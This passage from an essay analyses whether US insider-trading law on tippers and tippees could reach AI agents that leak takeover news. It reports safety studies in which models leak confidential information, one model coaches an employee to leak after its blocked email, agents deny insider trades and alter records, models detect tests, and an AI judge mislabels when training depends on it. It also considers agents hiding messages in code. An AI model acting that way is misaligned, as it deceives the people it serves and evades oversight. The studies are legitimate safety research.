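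Newer models do better on this scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated it with four models, two ways of prompting them to reason and three runs per combination, and every model refused. That is only 24 runs of a well-known test, and the paper calls for harder, less public scenarios.

A low failure rate on a familiar test may show only that the developer has fixed the model's behaviour on that test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had behaved badly in the company's related tests, such as those for blackmail. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so a model acting as an agent tended to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behave like an AI in fiction. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests lowered the failure rate, but it improved behaviour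 less in situations that looked different. Training the model to give people thoughtful advice on ethical dilemmas worked about as well on the tests with far less data, and it seemed to generalise better.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built a new leaking scenario and ran it 20 times on each of 13 recent models. An assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic finds evidence that the company is about to publish a misleading safety claim, and management tells it to drop the matter. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 runs, six other models did so in 1 run each, and six never did. That makes 9 leaks in 260 runs, or about 3.5%. With only 20 runs per model, even zero leaks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

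This count leaves out cases where an agent coaches a person to leak, which matter most for chains with a human intermediary. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, explained how a human could pass it on, and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies to look like a routine question. It also warned her of the risks and told her she did not have to act. Nobody in the scenario had suggested leaking. Because a person sent the post, it would not have counted as a leak by the agent, and Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to measure this kind of coaching.

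The motive was to correct a false safety claim, so the case is weak evidence about whether an agent would leak news of a takeover for profit. But it shows that an agent without access to outsiders can still get information to them by persuading someone who has that access. In the bank's chain, that person could be the analyst.

### From simulations to real firms

WhiteStone's agents reach the decision through a fixed script, which includes thoughts they supposedly had earlier, such as "we cannot afford to do nothing". Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the original GPT-4 experiment supplied both the role and the goal, so it does not show that the model developed a deceptive aim of its own. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program will trade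 and lie a quarter of the time, although nothing in it aims to mislead anyone.

Agents that traded in the study by Onyame and colleagues concealed the tip about 91% of the time. That rules out answering at random with even odds, but not a general bias towards one answer. Shkolnikov proposes comparing false denials of a trade with false admissions of one. If a model favours only the lie that protects its gains, the benefit of misleading someone probably influences its answer. Onyame and colleagues scored reports only after a trade, so their results do not allow this comparison. In Shkolnikov's own experiments on two families of open-weight models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without this influence, but in other tests the recipient's knowledge affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

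If a firm's agent trades on a tip and then denies it, the firm may be liable and its manager has been misled, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The agent's intent matters more to anyone who wants to use the false denial as evidence of a guilty mind, though a court would still have to decide whether that state of mind belonged to the agent, the firm or someone else.

A second limitation is that the seven models have 8 to 70 billion parameters and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Their absolute rates are probably a poor guide to what a leading model would do. The comparison between one agent and three is more robust, since every model did worse in a team, but nobody has shown that the gap persists in stronger models.

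Concealment also occurs in the newest models. Lynch and colleagues put recent models on the laptop of a fictional founder who wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs and DeepSeek V4 in all 20, compared with 1 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.8. These agents were following a user's requests, so the case is closer to version (b), but the results show that many current models will help hide financial misconduct.

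Low rates in newer models can also be misleading if the models recognise the test. Anthropic explained that it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three similar scenarios because the model often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. But an agent that suspects a test might also treat the scenario as a game and behave worse than it would at work.

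Using an AI judge is probably a smaller problem. A human annotator classified 700 of the runs by Onyame and colleagues without seeing the judge's answers and matched the judge on every one. Careless classification is therefore unlikely, although the annotator checked only runs from before the honesty training. The check also cannot show that the judge's definitions are right. The judge counts a reply that avoids the manager's question as deceptive, and any purchase of the shares as misaligned, whether or not the tip caused it. The second definition matches the awareness standard in Rule 10b5-1.

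AI judges are less reliable when they have a stake in the answer. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an order on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that the correct label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. The judge in the trading study had no such consequence to consider, but a model that a bank relies on to report another model's misconduct might, which could make its reports less reliable.

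The scenario also omits facts that a court would need. The colleague who sends the tip heard about the merger from "a reliable source", and the agents never learn who that source is, what duty it owed or what it gained by talking. Onyame and colleagues call every purchase an insider trade, which is reasonable for a safety test, but under American law the same purchase could be lawful or criminal depending on how the news first got out.

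## The first disclosure: breach of duty and personal benefit

Someone who trades on a tip usually owes no duty to the people on the other side of the trade. American courts hold such a trader liable only if someone earlier in the chain breached a duty by disclosing the information. This rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), which added that the disclosure is a breach only if the tipper personally benefits. If an AI agent made the first disclosure, it is hard to identify who breached a duty and even harder to identify who benefited.

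### Dirks and the work of analysts

Raymond Dirks worked for a New York brokerage and analysed insurance companies for large investors. In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding of America, told him that the company had vastly overstated its assets through fraud. Secrist said that regulators had failed to act on similar warnings from employees, and he urged Dirks to verify the fraud and make it public. Dirks went to Los Angeles, where senior managers denied the story but some employees confirmed it. He also pressed the Wall Street Journal's local bureau chief to write about it, but the journalist did not believe that such a large fraud could stay hidden.

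Throughout his investigation, Dirks discussed his findings with clients, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding holdings. The shares fell from $26 to below $15 in two weeks. California's insurance authorities impounded the company's records only after this fall, and then found evidence of the fraud. The SEC ruled that Dirks had aided violations of the securities laws by spreading the news to people who traded. Because he had helped expose the fraud, it limited his penalty to a censure.

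The SEC argued that anyone who knowingly receives MNPI from an insider inherits the insider's duty to disclose it or abstain from trading. The Court rejected this theory by six votes to three, finding it too close to the equal-information rule it had refused to adopt in *Chiarella*. It held that a tippee must disclose or abstain only if the insider breached a duty by passing on the information and the tippee knows or should know of the breach.

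Insiders sometimes disclose secrets without breaching a duty. An executive who talks to an analyst may have a good business reason, or may wrongly think that the information is already public. To separate such cases from improper tips, the Court looked at the purpose of the disclosure, which it judged by whether the insider benefits personally: "Absent some personal gain, there has been no breach of duty to stockholders." The benefit can be money or a better reputation that will lead to future earnings. A court may also infer a benefit from a relationship that suggests a quid pro quo, from an intention to benefit the particular recipient, or from a gift of information to a relative or friend who trades. The Court compared such a gift to the insider trading on the information and then giving the profits to the recipient.

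Secrist and the other employees gained nothing and wanted to expose a fraud, so neither they nor Dirks breached a duty. Some AI agents in recent safety tests resemble Secrist, such as the Claude model that helped a junior employee reveal a misleading safety claim. A disclosure with that purpose would probably not be a tip even if a human had made it alone.

The Court's main practical concern was for analysts, who "ferret out and analyze information", often by questioning executives. It feared that the SEC's rule would inhibit this work, which makes share prices more accurate. It also wanted a limit that people could apply in advance, instead of relying on the SEC's restraint in choosing whom to sue.

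### Gifts and intentions

For three decades it was unclear how much a tipper had to gain to be liable. *Beyond Dirks* (Nagy, 2016) describes a case then before the Supreme Court, which had to decide whether an investment banker committed fraud by sharing secrets with his brother if he expected nothing in return, and whether the banker's brother-in-law was liable for trading on them.

The banker was Maher Kara. His brother Michael passed the tips to Bassam Salman, Michael's friend and Maher's brother-in-law, who made over $1.5 million, according to the case summary in Midpage's *Salman v. United States*. Both brothers pleaded guilty and testified against Salman. He relied on a 2014 appeals decision, *Newman*, to argue that Maher had received nothing of financial value. In December 2016 the Court unanimously upheld his conviction. FindLaw, a legal reference site, explains that giving confidential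 information to a relative or friend who trades on it is enough by itself to meet the personal benefit requirement. But SEC Actions' *The Supreme Court Reaffirms Dirks In Salman* notes that the Court kept close to *Dirks* and adopted neither side's broader position, so the decision gives little guidance on tips to people the tipper barely knows.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York and so hears many securities cases, went further in *United States v. Martoma* (2018). Mathew Martoma had paid a doctor named Gilman for consultations about Alzheimer's disease, during which Gilman gave him confidential drug trial results. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Martoma*, the trial judge told the jury that it could find a benefit if Gilman had meant to benefit himself or Martoma, or had offered the information as a gift to develop a friendship.

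The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017 and amended its reasoning in 2018. Under the amended test, as the law firm Shearman & Sterling summarises it, the prosecution can show either a relationship that suggests a quid pro quo or a gift of confidential information intended to benefit the tippee. The court added, in a passage quoted in Herrick's *Second Circuit Amends Martoma Insider Trading Decision*, that juries can often infer a benefit when an insider deliberately discloses valuable information without a corporate purpose and expects the recipient to trade. Judge Pooler dissented, arguing that the majority was rewriting the benefit rule "more subtly" than before.

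An agent's recorded reasoning could match this description by showing that the agent disclosed a takeover on purpose, for no business reason, and expecting someone to trade on it. A jury could infer from the same facts that a human insider had benefited. But that inference holds only if the insider is capable of receiving a benefit.

### The argument that an AI cannot be a tipper

Suppose that the bank's deal agent discloses Arden's bid for Brightwater without any instruction to do so, and that the fund buys Brightwater shares. The fund's lawyers could argue as follows:

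1. A tippee is liable only if the tipper breached a duty.
2. A disclosure breaches the duty only if the tipper personally benefits.
3. Software owes no duty and receives no benefit.
4. So nobody downstream of an agent's unprompted disclosure is liable as a tippee.

Lawyers who write about AI and insider trading have mostly not addressed this argument. Michael and colleagues expressly leave the benefit requirement out of their analysis. Manabat writes that an AI's leak may create liability under a tipper/tippee theory, but does not explain who the tipper would be or what that tipper would gain.

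The firmest premise is that a tippee's liability depends on a breach by the tipper, since it restates *Dirks*. The main exception is Rule 14e-3, under which liability for trading on information about a tender offer requires no breach. Whether the tipper must also be convicted is a separate question. Carlton Fields' *Tippee Liability if the Tipper Is Not Guilty* describes *United States v. Klundt*, in which a federal jury in Illinois found a tippee guilty and the tipper not guilty. The verdicts can be consistent, because an acquittal means only that prosecutors failed to prove every element against that defendant. If the approach in *Klundt* is right, a prosecutor could pursue a trader without convicting anyone further up the chain, which would help when the first link is software. The prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody breached a duty.

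### Whether every breach requires a benefit

*Dirks* concerned insiders who owed a duty to their own company's shareholders. A case against the fund would instead rest on the misappropriation theory, because the bank advises the bidder. In *Salman* the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a tipper must benefit under that theory.

Lower courts disagree on whether misappropriation cases require proof of a personal benefit to the tipper. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), a Columbia Law School publication, reports that a federal trial court in New York required no benefit in 1989, but that the Second Circuit remarked in *Newman* that the elements of tipping liability are the same under the classical and misappropriation theories. The Eleventh Circuit requires a benefit, and the First Circuit has avoided the question.

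The blog argues against the requirement, using an example similar to Arden's bid. A company plans a takeover, and an employee reveals the plan without permission to an outsider who trades on it. The company loses exclusive use of its plan, and the loss is the same whether or not the employee benefits. Concern for analysts does not apply in such a case. Analysts question a company's executives about that company, which benefits its shareholders. But a bidder's bankers have no good reason to discuss a secret target with an analyst, since early buying would only raise the price.

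The Eleventh Circuit's main worry was that prosecutors can recast almost any classical case as misappropriation, because an insider who tips also betrays the company. Without a benefit requirement for misappropriation, *Dirks* would become "a dead letter". The blog would solve this by requiring a benefit whenever the facts fit the classical theory, whatever label the prosecutor chooses. This would work, but it would produce an odd result for banks. A banker who leaked the same takeover to the same fund would be liable only if he or she benefited when the bank advised Brightwater, but liable even without a benefit when it advised Arden.

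### The criminal statute

Prosecutors have also tried to avoid the benefit requirement by charging a different crime, under 18 U.S.C. § 1348. Proskauer's *Second Circuit Holds That a Personal Benefit Is Not Required* explains that this statute makes it a crime to knowingly execute a scheme to defraud. Prosecutors have argued that the *Dirks* test does not apply to it.

The leading case is *United States v. Blaszczak*. Prosecutors alleged that an employee of the federal agency that runs Medicare gave David Blaszczak, a former colleague turned consultant, advance news of changes to payment rates. Blaszczak passed it to partners at the hedge fund Deerfield, who bet against the companies that would lose money. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the trial judge told the jury that the ordinary securities fraud counts required a personal benefit, but gave no such instruction for § 1348. The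 jury acquitted every defendant on the ordinary counts and convicted some of them under § 1348. The benefit requirement, or the related need to prove that the traders knew of the benefit, may well explain the different verdicts.

In December 2019 the Second Circuit upheld the convictions and held that the benefit test does not apply to this kind of fraud. The Supreme Court then vacated that judgment because of a new ruling on what counts as property. Baker (2023), in *Second Circuit Opines on Scope of Supreme Court’s Kelly Precedent*, reports that in December 2022 the Second Circuit decided that the agency's plans were not property, sent the fraud counts back for dismissal, and returned the conspiracy counts to the trial court. The court did not decide the benefit question again because the outcome did not depend on it, but Judge Walker, joined by Judge Kearse, called it an anomaly that a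 criminal conviction should require fewer elements than a civil penalty for the same conduct.

Section 1348 may therefore apply without a personal benefit, but the 2019 ruling that held this no longer binds any court, and two of the three judges who reheard the case were uneasy about it. The property problem should be smaller for a takeover, because a bidder's plan has commercial value and the Supreme Court treated similar information as a kind of property in *O'Hagan*.

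Even without a benefit requirement, the fund's lawyers could still argue that nobody knowingly carried out a scheme, as Section 1348 requires, or deceived the source, as the misappropriation theory requires. An unprompted message from a deal agent does not obviously involve either.

### Duties and benefits around software

The SEC's list of confidential relationships refers only to persons, and Manabat points out that an AI system cannot face prison or a civil penalty. So it is hard to see how an agent could owe a legal duty of its own.

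Personal benefit is slightly less clear. Suppose the deal agent gives the fund's agent the news about Brightwater and receives useful market data in return. This looks like a quid pro quo, and the Court in *Dirks* told judges to examine objective facts, so they need not determine what anyone was thinking. But the data would go to the bank, which can use it to make money, so if anyone benefited, it was the bank. A firm can also gain indirectly, as Justice Blackmun argued in his dissent in *Dirks*. He cited a finding that one client had directed business worth about $25,000 in commissions to Dirks's firm, although the majority considered it unclear whether the firm ever received the money. Whether a court would treat the agent's disclosure as the bank's own act is a separate question of attribution.

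The claim that software cannot be a tipper matters much less if a person arranged the disclosure. Federal law forbids insiders to do "by means of any other person" what they may not do directly. A program is not a person, but prosecutors would hardly need that provision, because a banker who sends the news through an AI agent has disclosed it, just as if by email. The Court also recognised that outside advisers, such as lawyers and underwriters, can be tippers if they receive a company's secrets for the company's purposes and then breach their duty to it.

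Michael and colleagues explain that in the Second Circuit a tipper must only understand that the disclosure would violate a confidence. The tipper does not need to understand insider trading law. This standard covers the banker who plants the takeover in the deal agent's notes, but not an engineer who connects two agents without realising that one of them handles secrets.

An employee who suspects that an agent has too much access and decides not to check falls between these cases. This deliberate ignorance might help to prove a guilty state of mind, as Michael and colleagues argue, but it does not establish a personal benefit. *Dirks* requires a benefit from the disclosure itself. An afternoon saved by not restricting the agent's access, or a bonus for getting the system running early, would come from the careless set-up instead. Either gain is hard to describe as the reward for a tip unless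 the employee wanted the information to reach a trader.

### Breaches further along the chain

Even if a court accepted all three premises, the fund's lawyers would have shown only that nobody is liable as the agent's tippee. A person who receives the news may owe a separate duty of confidentiality, and breaching that duty can start a new chain of tipper and tippee.

*SEC v. Payton*, which CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses, is a human example. Dallas, an associate at the law firm advising IBM on its purchase of the software company SPSS, told his friend Martin about the deal in confidence. Martin told his roommate Conradt, who worked for a broker, and Conradt told his colleagues Payton and Durant. The two bought SPSS shares, and a jury found them civilly liable. Martin owed Dallas a duty because they had a history of sharing confidences, and he breached it by telling Conradt, so the SEC did not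 need to show that Dallas was a tipper. The trial judge, following *Newman*, still required evidence that Martin had benefited.

In the bank's chain, the analyst could be in Martin's position. He works for the bank and owes it confidentiality no matter how he learned the news. If he recognises what the summary reveals and passes it to the fund for money or as a gift to a friend, he is a tipper, and it no longer matters that software made the first disclosure. The fund could also owe a duty, for example if it had signed a confidentiality agreement about the deal.

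Without such a relationship, a recipient may be free to trade even on information it knows is confidential. *Dirks* cites an earlier case in which an investment bank received a takeover target's secrets while negotiating for a client. Shareholders later accused the bank of trading on those secrets, but an appeals court found no basis for tippee liability because the two sides had negotiated at arm's length. A modern confidentiality agreement could change that result under the misappropriation theory.

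Breaking into a computer may lead to liability even when the hacker owes no duty. In *SEC v. Dorozhko*, a hacker obtained a healthcare company's unreleased earnings report and traded less than an hour later. A trial court ruled against the SEC in 2008 because he owed no duty to the company or to the people he traded with. The Second Circuit revived the case in 2009. It held that a lie can be fraud even when the liar owes no duty, and it sent the case back to determine whether this intrusion had involved a lie. Manabat's reading that the hack itself is sufficient is too strong, because posing as an authorised user is a lie but exploiting a flaw in the code may be only theft.

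If the fund's agent logs in to the bank's deal room with a banker's password, it poses as the banker, and a court might call that deceptive. An agent that opens a folder the bank forgot to restrict misrepresents nothing, so the SEC probably could not rely on *Dorozhko*. In either case, Manabat doubts that the SEC would bring an insider trading case over an autonomous agent's hacking, because the SEC has said it is focusing on traditional cases.

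### Whether to keep the benefit test

Critics have attacked the test since the Court adopted it. In his dissent, Blackmun argued that shareholders lose the same amount whatever the insider's motive, and that the scienter requirement already protected executives who made honest mistakes, since they do not intend to defraud anyone. *The Misconceived Personal-Benefit Requirement of Insider Trading Law* (Davis, 2025) makes a more basic objection. The Court treats the tipper's benefit as a stand-in for the profit the tipper would have made by trading, but liability does not depend on profit, because an insider who trades on a secret and loses money has still broken the law. Davis argues that the wrong is the unauthorised trade, and that the tippee's trade should stand in for one the tipper might have made.

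Davis also thinks Regulation FD has made the concern for analysts out of date, since companies may no longer privately give them material news. This weakens the Court's reason but does not remove it, because a breach of Regulation FD is not by itself securities fraud. Without a benefit test, an executive who said too much to an analyst would face a greater risk of a fraud charge.

Vollmer (2021), in *Explaining Dirks*, defends a narrow version of the personal benefit test. Vollmer concludes from the drafts of Justice Powell, who wrote the opinion, that the Court used "personal benefit" mainly to mean cash or something else of value, received within a short time. On this reading, a jury could infer such a gain from a gift or an intention to benefit someone, but neither proved it on its own. *Martoma* is hard to reconcile with this view. The narrow test would give people clearer warning of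 what is illegal, but it would also let an insider enrich a stranger at the shareholders' expense.

The choice between these positions matters less for AI agents than it may seem, because abolishing the benefit test would not create a duty where an agent acted alone. Abolishing it would matter most when a person with a duty deliberately used an agent to spread the information and nobody can prove what that person got in return.

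### The four versions

In version (a), the accident, there is probably no tipper. The employee who gave the scheduling agent too much access did not mean to disclose the takeover and gained nothing from it, and the analyst thought the news was common knowledge. The result would be the same without the benefit test, because an honest mistake also rules out scienter. If Arden's bid were a tender offer, the fund might still be liable under Rule 14e-3.

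The banker in version (b) is the tipper, and the agents are the means of disclosure. A payment from the fund would satisfy every reading of *Dirks*, and giving the information as a gift to a friend who trades there would be enough under *Salman*. If the banker hardly knows the fund's managers and received nothing, prosecutors would need § 1348, a court that requires no personal benefit in misappropriation cases, or the broad inference from *Martoma*. Arden's consent would be a better defence than any argument about software, because the banker would then have deceived nobody.

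The argument that an AI cannot be a tipper is strongest in version (c), in which the agents act unprompted. That argument fails if the analyst realises that the news is confidential and passes it on as a favour, because he then commits his own breach. If he does not realise this, there may be no tippee in the chain unless a court attributes the agent's disclosure to the bank. Attribution would establish a duty, since the bank owes Arden confidentiality, and perhaps a benefit, if the fund rewarded the bank with trading commissions. It would still be strange to say that the bank defrauded its client when nobody who worked there intended to.

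The covert channel in version (d) affects the evidence more than the legal elements. If a banker ordered the hidden message, the breach is the banker's alone, because the analyst passed on a message he could not read. Hiding the news also makes it harder to claim a legitimate business purpose, which helps prosecutors who rely on *Martoma*. If the agents developed the code themselves, the concealment may look like guilt, but it makes liability less likely because the analyst, the only person in the chain who might have become a tipper, cannot recognise news he cannot read.

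## Relays and remote recipients: what they must know

A trader at the end of a chain is liable as a tippee only if the first disclosure was a breach and the trader knew enough about it. That knowledge is harder to prove when the trader is further from the source, because people who pass on news often leave out where it came from.

How much a recipient must know also depends on who brings the case. The SEC brings civil cases and must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. Criminal prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt and, at least in New York, must show that the recipient knew more than a civil case requires.

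### The civil standard

The Second Circuit's *SEC v. Obus* (2012) set the civil test. In May 2001 Thomas Strickland worked at GE Capital, which was offering to finance a takeover of SunSource. The SEC alleged that he told Peter Black, a college friend at a hedge fund, about the deal, and that Black told his boss, Nelson Obus. The same day, Obus called SunSource's chief executive, who remembered Obus saying that "a little birdie in Connecticut" had told him about a sale. Two weeks later the fund bought 287,200 SunSource shares at $4.75 each. They closed at $9.50 on the day the deal became public, giving the fund a paper profit of over $1.3 million.

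Strickland and Black denied that there had been a tip. The trial court ruled for all three men without a trial, partly because GE Capital's internal investigation had found no breach of duty. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that an employer's conclusion cannot bind a jury. A jury could presumably also reject a bank's conclusion that its agent's disclosure was a harmless malfunction.

The court set out what the SEC must prove about each person in a chain:

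1. The tipper had a duty of confidentiality, deliberately or recklessly gave the information to someone who could use it for trading, and benefited.
2. A recipient in the middle knew or had reason to know that the information came from a breach, and deliberately or recklessly passed it on for his or her own benefit.
3. The final recipient knew or had reason to know of the breach, and traded while knowingly in possession of the information.

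The benefit in the second step is easy to show. Black would satisfy it if he hoped to please his boss.

"Reason to know" sounds like negligence, which is not enough for securities fraud. The court answered that the phrase applies only to the recipient's knowledge of the breach. The trade or further tip must still be intentional or reckless, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *Intent to Reconcile*, Vissichelli (2013) objects that this combines a negligence standard with an actual-knowledge standard and gives courts no workable way to apply them. The criticism seems fair, since two judges could easily disagree about when an ordinary investor should have suspected a breach.

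The test is easier to apply to professionals because it considers the recipient's sophistication and any red flags. Black knew what Strickland did for a living. Obus may have known less, but after his call, Black warned him that Strickland would lose his job, and Obus offered to find Strickland another one. A jury could infer that Obus realised Strickland had done something wrong. JD Supra's *Another High Profile SEC Trial Loss* reports that the SEC still lost at trial.

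Under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, a court can treat recipients as knowing a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Second Circuit cited an earlier case about traders at the end of a chain who did not ask about the source "because they did not want to know".

### The criminal standard

The Second Circuit required more in *United States v. Newman* (2014). Todd Newman and Anthony Chiasson managed portfolios at two hedge funds, which made about $4 million and $68 million by trading on early earnings figures from Dell and NVIDIA.

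The Dell figures started with Rob Ray, in the company's investor relations department. He told an outside analyst, Sandy Goyal, who told Jesse Tortora, an analyst at Newman's fund. Tortora told Newman and Sam Adondakis, an analyst at Chiasson's fund, and Adondakis told Chiasson. Newman was three steps from Ray and Chiasson four. The NVIDIA figures went from Chris Choi, in the finance department, to an acquaintance from church, then to another analyst and his circle, and then to Newman and Chiasson. Both managers were four steps from Choi. When the appeals court ruled, prosecutors had charged neither Ray nor Choi.

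A jury convicted both managers in 2012, and the judge sentenced Newman to 54 months in prison and Chiasson to 78. The judge had told the jury that it could convict only if the defendants knew of a breach of confidentiality, but refused to add that they also had to know the insiders benefited. The Second Circuit held that this refusal was an error. Under *Dirks* the benefit is part of the breach, so a recipient must know of the benefit to know of the breach.

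The court also found the evidence too weak for any jury to convict. Adondakis had told Chiasson only that Goyal "was talking to someone within Dell", and had not specifically said that the source of the NVIDIA information worked at NVIDIA. Although Adondakis and Tortora were cooperating with the prosecution, both testified that they knew of no benefit to the insiders. The court considered it inconceivable that a jury could be sure the managers knew of a benefit when the analysts who had informed them did not.

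Prosecutors argued that figures so accurate and well timed must have come from inside. But Goyal had once forecast a quarter's results for Dell without inside information, predicting revenue of $16.071 billion against a reported $16.077 billion and getting earnings per share exactly right. Dell's staff also regularly gave analysts similar figures ahead of announcements. The court concluded that the evidence fitted innocence as well as guilt, so no reasonable jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that the managers knew the information came from insiders or deliberately avoided knowing it. It did not find that they were ignorant of the source.

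### What survives of *Newman*

The court also found that the insiders gained too little, since Ray got only career advice and Choi got nothing of value, but this part of the ruling has not survived. It required a close relationship that produced an exchange of something valuable. In *Salman*, the Supreme Court rejected that requirement for cases where an insider gives information to a friend or relative, and a Seventh Circuit opinion on FindLaw describes *Newman* as "disapproved" on this point. Judge Pooler, dissenting in *Martoma*, accused the Second Circuit majority of overruling *Newman* without convening the full court.

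The Second Circuit still requires knowledge of the benefit. Richard Lee, a former portfolio manager at SAC Capital, pleaded guilty in 2013 to trading on inside information and asked to withdraw the plea in 2017. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Drops Insider Trading Charges After Guilty Plea Found Insufficient*, the court ruled it had to vacate the plea to conform with *Newman*, and prosecutors then dropped the case.

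| | Civil case | Criminal case in the Second Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of duty | Knew or had reason to know | Knew |
| Tipper's benefit | Not a separate item in *Obus* | Knew |
| Trade or further tip | Intentional or reckless | Wilful: realised it was wrongful |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

The civil entry for the tipper's benefit is debatable. If the benefit is part of the breach, as the court reasoned in *Newman*, even a civil defendant should not be liable without some reason to know of it.

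Remote recipients can still lose civil cases. Four months after *Newman*, the trial judge in *SEC v. Payton* (2015) refused to dismiss the claim against two brokers who had traded on news of IBM's purchase of SPSS. The brokers were as many steps removed from the lawyer who first shared the news as Newman was from Ray. A jury later found them liable.

### Three kinds of intermediary

A knowing relay passes on information that they know, or have reason to know, came from a breach. According to the SEC, Black was one. The relay is the tippee of one contact and the tipper of the next, and can be liable without buying a share. What the relay repeats also affects whether the next recipient is liable. Adondakis knew that someone inside Dell was talking, but the little he passed on to Chiasson could not support Chiasson's conviction.

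The analyst in version (a) is an unwitting human intermediary. He believes that news of Arden's bid for Brightwater is already public, so he lacks scienter and is not liable. His innocence probably does not protect the fund automatically. If there had been a breach higher up and a fund manager had learned of it from somebody else, the manager would have the required knowledge. The fund's lawyers could reply that the test in *Obus* describes middle recipients who act knowingly and for their own benefit, which the analyst did not. Usually the question will not arise, since someone who does not know that news is confidential cannot warn the next person.

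The third kind is an AI agent that summarises a document and drops the source, as the bank's scheduling agent does. Its effect on the next recipient is much the same as the analyst's. Whether a court would treat the agent's awareness as its user's is a separate question. Unlike a human relay, the agent may have logs that record exactly what it read and wrote. In *Newman* the prosecution had to reconstruct each conversation from the memories of cooperating witnesses. But a log showing that the warning disappeared before the summary reached the fund would be good evidence for the defence.

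### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the deal agent's notes contain this entry: "Deal team only. Arden's finance chief confirms the board will approve the Brightwater bid on the 14th, at 40% above market." The scheduling agent shortens it to "Arden's board will approve a bid for Brightwater on the 14th, at a 40% premium."

| Fact in the notes | What it tells the fund | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
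| Only the deal team may read it | The news is confidential | No |
| Arden's finance chief supplied it | It came from an insider who trusted the bank | No |
| The target and the premium | What to buy and how far it may rise | Yes |
| The date | When to buy | Yes |

This is a good summary by ordinary standards, but it keeps everything a trader could use and omits both facts that would have put the trader on notice. A model could also mistakenly add "reportedly", which would make a secret look like published news.

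A recipient may still be able to tell from the remaining facts that they came from an insider. The Second Circuit accepted in *Newman* that information can be so detailed and proprietary that a recipient must realise it came from inside the company. Analysts routinely forecast earnings, but no public model predicts the date on which a board will approve a secret bid. A professional who reads the summary therefore has some reason to know that the source was an insider. This helps the SEC, but it helps a criminal prosecutor much less, because the court added that a recipient cannot infer from detail alone why the source disclosed the information, and nothing in the summary suggests that anyone benefited.

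This could tempt a fund to have its agent strip the sources from everything it receives. Conscious avoidance is the natural argument against such a fund, but a setting that shortens documents is not enough to prove it. Someone at the fund must have suspected a breach and chosen not to learn about it. A manager who turns off source citations after a suspiciously good tip is therefore much more likely to be liable than one who never knew the option existed.

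### Acting through an innocent party

The test in *Obus* has a gap. It makes a tipper liable for giving information to someone who will probably trade on it, or who will pass it on for personal benefit. An unwitting intermediary does neither, so a banker could try to escape liability by choosing a messenger who doesn't understand the message.

Two statutes close most of this gap. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they or someone else performed it directly is punishable as if they had committed the crime, even if whoever performs the act is innocent. Section 20(b) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids anyone to do "through or by means of any other person" what the Act forbids them to do directly, and it also applies in civil cases.

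Both fit version (b). The banker tells the deal agent to put the takeover into its notes, expecting payment when the news reaches the fund. It would have been a tip if the banker had phoned the fund with the same news for the same payment. Section 2(b) treats the two routes alike, even though two programs and an innocent analyst carried the message. Its wording also suits software fairly well, because it refers to causing an act without specifying who or what performs it. The analyst meets section 20(b)'s requirement of another "person".

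The prosecution must still prove that the banker had a duty, benefited and acted wilfully, because neither statute replaces the elements of the offence. The banker's guilt also does not determine whether the fund is liable. A manager who paid for the tip knows everything that *Newman* requires, regardless of what the summary left out, but a manager who was not part of the arrangement may know none of it.

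Section 2(b) does not cover version (c) because nobody wilfully caused the disclosure. Nothing would have leaked if the bank had not installed the agent, but a person who tells an agent to improve returns has not, by that alone, chosen the crime the agent later commits in pursuing those returns. Section 20(b) has the same difficulty, since no person is using another to do something forbidden. Treating the agent as the guilty party and the humans as its innocent instruments would leave no one to punish.

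Some cases would start as version (c) and move closer to version (b). Suppose a manager at the bank discovers that the agent has been sending deal news to the fund, notices that the fund's commissions have risen, and lets it continue. The earlier disclosures remain unprompted. A prosecutor could argue that the manager wilfully caused the later ones, although the defence would answer that failing to stop something is different from causing it.

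### When the jury acquits the tipper

If a trader's liability depends on the tipper's breach, acquitting the tipper seems to clear the trader too. This issue arose in *United States v. Klundt*. According to the SEC's *Complaint* in the parallel civil case, Christopher Klundt tipped David Sargent, a close friend and former colleague, about the education company Chegg. Prosecutors put Sargent's profit at $110,000. In January 2023 a jury acquitted Klundt of all charges and Sargent of conspiracy, but found Sargent guilty of insider trading. The trial court later set aside that guilty verdict.

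The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in 2023 that the indictment did not accuse Sargent of stealing the information from Klundt, an accusation that would have contradicted the claim that the two had conspired. So the prosecution had no second breach to rely on. Sargent argued that the jury had reached opposite verdicts on the same evidence and instructions. Securities Docket's *Court Enters Judgment of Acquittal for Lawyer Previously Convicted of Insider Trading* reports that Judge Manish Shah acquitted him in December 2023. According to ABA Journal (2023), he did so because the verdicts were inconsistent. The judge also granted a new trial as alternative relief, according to Taft, the firm that defended Sargent.

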